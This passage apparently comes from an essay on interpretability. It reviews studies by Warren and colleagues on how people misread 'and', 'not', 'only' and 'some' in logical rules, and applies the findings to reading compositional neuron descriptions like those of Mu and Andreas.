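Both groups of researchers explain the gap by the number of cases a reader has to imagine. "Not (A or B)" leaves one case, in which both are false. "Not (A and B)" leaves three: both are false, only A is true, or only B is true. Many people seem to stop after thinking of the case in which both are false. Some may also read "and" as "or", as in "the car is available in blue and silver".

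*Using Insights from Psychology and Language to Improve How People Reason* (Warren, Mulholland and colleagues, 2017) reports a second study, with 28 people, which found similar problems with "some" and "only". One question asked whether people who have only sons and people who have only non-male children must be separate classes. Half of the participants said yes, but someone without children belongs to both classes, because "only" doesn't require that there be any children.

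"Some" causes the opposite mistake. "Some of the students are industrious" usually suggests that others aren't, but in description logic "has_child some MALE" also covers people who have only sons.

The hardest questions put one restriction inside another. For example, suppose the children of every member of class X have only daughters, and one of Anna's children has a son. It follows that Anna isn't in X, but 43% of participants missed this. Participants averaged 62% correct on eight such questions, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

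### Changing the words

The 2017 study tested whether different keywords would help. It replaced "and" with "intersection", "and not" with "except", "some" with "including", and "only" with "noneOrOnly". "Including" reminds readers that other children may exist, and "noneOrOnly" reminds them that there may be none. The 30 participants came from two universities and an industrial laboratory, and most had some knowledge of logic.

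| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Time before | Time after | Statistically clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "intersection" in a negated conjunction | 25% | 80% | 75 s | 53 s | accuracy |
| "except" | 70% | 82% | 82 s | 61 s | time |
| "including" and "noneOrOnly", single restrictions | 61% | 75% | 45 s | 35 s | both |
| "including" and "noneOrOnly", nested restrictions | 62% | 58% | 71 s | 70 s | neither |

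The gain from "intersection" is large, but it comes from comparing 15 people in the new study with the 12 in the first one. The other 15 people in the new study saw the word in a different position, as IntersectionOf(...), and 67% of them answered correctly. The result for "except" compares two groups within the same study, but their questions also placed the words for "and" and "or" differently. The results for "including" and "noneOrOnly" again compare different studies, so differences between the participants could explain part of these results.

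Some rewordings did not help. Replacing "not ... some" with the more natural "not ... any" made no clear difference. The reminders in "including" and "noneOrOnly" were apparently not enough for the nested questions, where a person has to combine two or more cases for the inner restriction with two or more for the outer one. New keywords don't reduce the number of cases.

Several participants in the first study said that diagrams would have helped, but Warren and colleagues did not test any.

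### Reading a neuron formula

These findings suggest two ways someone is likely to misread "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". If the brackets are missing, as in some of the formulas Mu and Andreas print, a reader may apply "AND NOT blue" only to rivers and expect the neuron to fire on a blue lake. A reader who takes "and" to combine two groups, as in "friends and colleagues", could make a worse mistake and think the neuron fires on water, rivers, and anything that isn't blue.

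Another mistake is likely when the neuron doesn't fire. Even if the description is accurate, its silence leaves three possibilities:

- The pixel is blue and shows neither water nor a river, such as part of the sky.
- It isn't blue and shows neither, such as part of a grey road.
- It shows blue water.

Nine of the 12 participants in the 2014 study got this kind of negated conjunction wrong. A reader who overlooks the third possibility will conclude that there is no water. The familiar subject should make this mistake less likely than it was with events and qualities, but readers could still easily make it with a longer formula.

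The evidence on "except" supports a rewording such as "water or river, except where it is blue". The comma and word order show that the exception applies to both water and river, and "where it is blue" shows that the formula is about pixels, not whole pictures. The gain is likely to be modest, because people in the experiment read "except" faster but were not clearly more accurate.

The word "except" would also suit the ten-concept formula for unit 106, which would become a list of eight sports grounds "except football fields and railings". It works less well when additions and exclusions alternate. When Warren and colleagues tested an exception to an exception to an exception, only 60% of participants got the answer right, even when the description used "except".

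Formulas built by beam search have another possible layout. The last concept added can settle whether the formula is true, so a reader can start there and work backwards. The formula for unit 870, with P for the premise and H for the hypothesis, was

(((P:man AND NOT H:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing.

Read backwards, it becomes a list of questions:

1. Does the hypothesis contain "dancing"? If so, the formula is true.
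2. Otherwise, does the premise contain "woman"? If so, it is false.
3. Otherwise, does the hypothesis contain "eating"? If so, it is true.
4. Otherwise, does the hypothesis contain "man"? If so, it is false.
5. Otherwise, it is true if the premise contains "man".

The list needs no brackets, and a reader can stop at the first "yes", but each of its five lines takes time. The list also depends on order, which may be a disadvantage. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from ordered ones. The list may therefore be better for checking one sentence pair than for understanding what the neuron detects in general.

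### Reading nested restrictions

Suppose a neuron in a network for detecting fraud has the description

A ⊓ ∀t.(B ⊓ ∃t.C),

where A is an asset account, B a business account, C a criminal account, and t means "sends money to". In the notation that Warren's participants used, this is "A and (t only (B and (t some C)))".

A reader will probably picture an asset account that pays several businesses, each of which pays a criminal account. The expression covers that case, but it also covers an asset account that pays nobody, because "only" is true when there are no payments. The businesses may also pay other accounts, although "some" may suggest otherwise.

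The asset accounts that the expression excludes are even harder to identify. They are the ones that pay at least one account that either isn't a business or pays no criminal. To work this out, a reader has to turn "only" into "at least one" and then negate a conjunction, which combines two of the difficulties that Warren and colleagues found.

Replacing "only" with "noneOrOnly" would remind readers that an account without payments also qualifies, but the results for nested restrictions give little reason to expect fewer mistakes overall. Another option is to name the inner restriction, for example by calling a business that pays a criminal a "front". Four of the eight nested questions in the 28-person study did this, and participants did no better on those (60% correct, on average) than on the other four (64%). This is weak evidence because the questions weren't matched, but it fits with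 the alien experiments, where new definitions made descriptions harder to use.

A full sentence can state the cases that readers tend to overlook: "an asset account whose payments, if it makes any, all go to businesses that each pay at least one criminal account and perhaps others". This description is longer than the formula, and it would also need testing on readers.

Changing the description may sometimes be better than changing its wording. If the neuron doesn't fire on accounts without payments, adding the condition ∃t.Thing excludes them. The expression becomes longer, but it matches what most readers would have assumed. If the neuron does fire on such accounts, listing them separately would be clearer.

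### From rules and ontologies to neurons

People probably make the same errors with "and", "not" and "only" when they read neuron descriptions, because the likely readers resemble the people who made those errors. Most of Warren's participants knew some logic, and some of the experts also got the hardest questions wrong. Neuron formulas also use the same operators, especially AND NOT.

The error rates are less likely to carry over to neuron formulas. Warren's participants had to combine several statements and judge a conclusion, which is harder than checking whether a formula is true of one picture. The task with aliens is closer to checking a formula, and most of the added complexity there slowed participants down without clearly reducing their accuracy. But those participants were given every fact in words. Someone who applies a neuron formula to a photograph also has to decide whether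 a pond counts as "water" or a bluish grey as "blue".

Readers also look for a theme in a neuron description, which none of the rule and ontology studies tested. Someone who reads a formula listing eight sports grounds will expect the neuron to fire on a ninth, although the formula strictly excludes it. This would count as an error in a logic experiment, but for a neuron it may be the better prediction. One of Warren's participants said that familiar names allowed some reliance on common sense, while another found it easier to reason about anonymous things, where intuition couldn't interfere. For neuron descriptions, intuition is probably both the main benefit of familiar labels and a common source of mistakes.

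The rules in these experiments were also correct by definition, whereas neuron formulas only roughly match where a neuron fires. For unit 483, adding "AND NOT blue" to "water OR river" barely raised the IoU. A reader who overlooked the exception would therefore predict where the neuron fires almost as well as one who read the formula correctly. The exception matters more for predicting what happens when the water changes colour, as in Mu and Andreas's test with the swimming hole.
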